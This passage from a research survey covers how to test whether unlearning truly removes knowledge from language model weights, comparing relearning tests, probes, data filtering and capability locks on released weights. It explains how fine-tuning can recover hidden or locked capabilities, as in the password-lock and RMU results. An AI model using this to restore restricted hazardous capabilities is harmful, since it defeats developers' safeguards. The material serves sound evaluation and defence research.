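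Deeb and Roger's *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) introduced a widely used test of unlearning that does not require knowing where a fact is stored. The test is based on a strict definition of removal, under which the weights and the answer have zero mutual information. Suppose a model has learned whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. After complete removal, the weights should be the same, apart from chance, as they would have been if the other year had been correct.

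The test uses a set of facts, none of which can be inferred from the others. The researchers apply unlearning to all of them, then train the model on some and test it on the rest. If the training facts reveal nothing about the test facts, any improvement on the test facts must come from information still in the weights. This avoids a weakness of ordinary relearning tests, which cannot easily distinguish facts still stored in the weights from facts the model has learned again.

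Deeb and Roger applied the test mainly to Llama 3 8B. They divided each collection into five sets of 157 questions, trained on four sets and tested on the fifth. Three collections covered the years of major events, general knowledge and hazardous science, all of which the model had learned in pretraining. A fourth consisted of random birthdays for invented people, which the researchers taught the model first.

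They tried RMU and two other methods. One raises the model's loss on the facts to forget while keeping it low on other text, and the other trains on wrong answers. They measured success with a recovery rate:

recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after training) / (accuracy of the original model after the same training)

For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method when unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy elsewhere by no more than 5%. Most of the knowledge had been hidden rather than removed. Even when stronger unlearning with RMU damaged the model so badly that its accuracy on other knowledge fell to chance, its accuracy on the forgotten years was still high after training.

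This rate is higher than a recovery fraction that counts only the score above guessing. If the original model scored 70% on four-option questions, a rate of 0.88 would correspond to a score of 61.6%. Guessing would score 25%, so the recovery fraction would be 36.6/45, or 0.81, which is still most of the knowledge.

The two methods other than RMU gave a different result on the birthdays, with a rate below 35%. Deeb and Roger also trained a model that had never learned the birthdays, and it reached at most 31.2% accuracy. If the original model scored close to 100%, the two methods had brought it down nearly to that level. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts added by fine-tuning are stored more superficially and are easier to remove. They warn that experiments on such facts can make unlearning look more robust than it is for knowledge from pretraining. The same warning applies to locks tested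 only on invented people, including El Feghali and colleagues' tiered models.

Deeb and Roger checked that their test could detect hidden facts by building a model that was certain to contain some. They taught it birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, and the test brought it back to 83%.

A positive result from this test is more conclusive than a negative one, because a model might hide each fact separately, so that training on some facts would not expose the others. The test also doesn't work for general skills such as programming, because researchers cannot divide them into parts that reveal nothing about each other. This is a serious limitation for access control, which mostly concerns skills.

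### Comparing tests on models with known contents

Unlearning research uses several other internal tests, but until recently nobody had checked them on models whose contents were known. Kaleem did this in November 2026 with two small models, GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B. He invented 156 people, each with a birth city, and taught the models the cities of 108 of them. The models then had to forget the cities of 48 of those 108 and remember the cities of the other 60. The 48 people whose cities he never taught to any model served as a control.

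He compared models that had learned the 48 cities, models that had never learned them, and models that certainly still stored them but no longer output them. To make the last kind, he applied unlearning only to the upper layers, such as the final block. The lower layers still process every input as before, so whatever they encoded remains.

Kaleem scored each test by how well it separated a model from one that had never learned the cities, where 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. Asking questions scored only 0.52 to 0.55 on the models with hidden facts, so their answers were useless as evidence of removal. Two internal tests did better. One was a probe, a simple classifier that tries to read the city from the model's internal vectors. The other was a relearning test, close to Deeb and Roger's, which trains the model on half of the people and checks for improvement on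 the other half.

He then applied the same tests to Qwen3 after real unlearning. NPO, one of the methods in the table, trains the model not to give the forgotten answer. The relearning figure for hidden facts covers both models.

| | Probe, last layer | Relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Facts hidden on purpose | 0.83–0.88 | 0.65–0.80 |
| NPO | 0.57–0.62 | 0.58–0.61 |
| RMU | 0.50 | 0.82 |

RMU had removed the facts completely according to the probe, but in the relearning test they were as recoverable as facts hidden on purpose. Kaleem suggests that the weights may stay close to their earlier values even when the internal vectors no longer carry a readable trace. Kodama and colleagues show that this can happen in small networks. The relearning evidence against NPO is weaker, because 0.58 to 0.61 is not far above 0.5 and Kaleem ran the test against only one model that had never learned the facts.

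Unlearning can also be detected from a model's output probabilities, without access to its internals. A model that never learned where someone was born should not systematically rank the true city below the others. Every unlearned model gave the true city a far lower probability than a model that had never learned the fact. Part of this drop was general damage, but the probabilities fell further for people whose birthplaces had been unlearned than for people no model had learned about. A suspiciously improbable answer can therefore be evidence to an auditor that the model has seen it. The auditor needs a matched model that never saw the answer for comparison, and Kaleem's tests covered only small models and one-word facts.

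*Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026), a larger comparison of 398 saved models from eight unlearning methods, supports the use of internal measures. It found that models which appeared to have forgotten often retained internal access to the knowledge, and that an internal measure taken before any attack predicted how much each model would later recover.

### Data filtering as a reference

A perfectly unlearned model would behave like one trained without the material, so data filtering is a natural reference. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered medicine out of a large collection of educational web pages while trying to keep biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights.

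Filtering out individual tokens removed as much medical knowledge as filtering out whole documents, and did less damage to knowledge of biology. If a history article contains two sentences on treating cholera, a document filter has to keep or discard the whole article, while a token filter can discard only those sentences.

The effect of filtering grew with scale. At the largest size, an unfiltered model needed about 1/7,000 of the training compute to match the token-filtered model's performance on medical text, and about 1/30 to match the document-filtered model's. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and were 10 times as robust to adversarial fine-tuning as a leading unlearning method.

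These figures are not directly comparable with the compute ratios of 0.42 to 0.53 for filtering in Roland and colleagues' experiments, although they look far better. Rathi and Radford removed medical passages wherever their classifier found them, whereas Roland and colleagues held back small collections of specialist documents from a much larger body of general text. Rathi and Radford also calculated compute from models of several sizes, while Roland and colleagues used the steps of a single run.

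Filtering training data can also remove knowledge only partly. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, trained on English documents, learned basic French from phrases scattered through them. A filter that misses a small share of the text on a subject may leave some knowledge for a key to bring out.

Rathi and Radford found that, for medicine, their token-filtered models applied refusal training better than an unfiltered model did. This is evidence against the concern that a model ignorant of a subject may not recognise requests it should refuse. A developer can therefore filter a domain and still have the model tell ordinary users that it won't answer.

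### The dilemma for released weights

Authorised users want a key that is small and quick to apply. But a very small key can restore a broad capability only if the model's weights still support it. If the developer releases those weights, other people may also be able to restore the capability without the key, since any change with the same effect will work. In the experiments on password locks, a little ordinary training was often enough to restore the locked capability.

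A small key gives strong reason to presume that recovery is easy, but it doesn't prove it. Cryptography routinely protects large files with short keys, and nobody could try every possible value of a 208-bit key. An attacker training a model has more to go on, because the loss usually falls gradually as training approaches a working solution, while an encrypted file gives no hint when a guess is nearly right. A secure lock on released weights would have to remove those hints.

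Tiered models come closest to this, but the attacks they resisted targeted individual facts from invented biographies. An attacker has many more ways to recover a general skill.

Deeb and Roger point out that safety may not require removing information completely, since making it hard enough to reach could be sufficient. But measuring how hard it is to reach is difficult. Developers have repeatedly overestimated protections that resisted the attacks they tried, and they cannot withdraw released weights when someone finds a better attack.

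The most direct response to the dilemma is to store the capability separately and leave it out of the public model. A developer can delete GRAM's modules before releasing a model, or withhold a LoRA trained on top of a model that learned from filtered data. An outsider then has to teach the public model the domain instead of reactivating knowledge it already has. In Roland and colleagues' test, GRAM resisted retraining almost as well as data filtering did, unlike the unlearning method MaxEnt.

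This security makes the key larger and more valuable. At two bytes per weight, a GRAM module of 49.2 million weights is about 98 megabytes, nearly 4 million times the size of the 26-byte key. The module also contains the restricted capability, so a developer worried about theft would keep it on its own servers and give authorised users access there.

Boglioni and colleagues' results suggest a way to combine unlearning with knowledge of where facts are stored. When they gave a simple unlearning method the exact location of the weights that held the facts, it erased the facts thoroughly and made them hard to recover. A developer could direct a restricted domain into chosen weights during training, erase those weights before release and keep the original values as the key. Wybitul and colleagues' finding that separated knowledge is easier to unlearn without collateral damage also supports this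 approach.

Boglioni and colleagues' experiment used facts such as phone numbers and driving licences, which a model can hardly learn from other data. A subject such as virology would be harder to confine to chosen weights because it overlaps heavily with ordinary biology.
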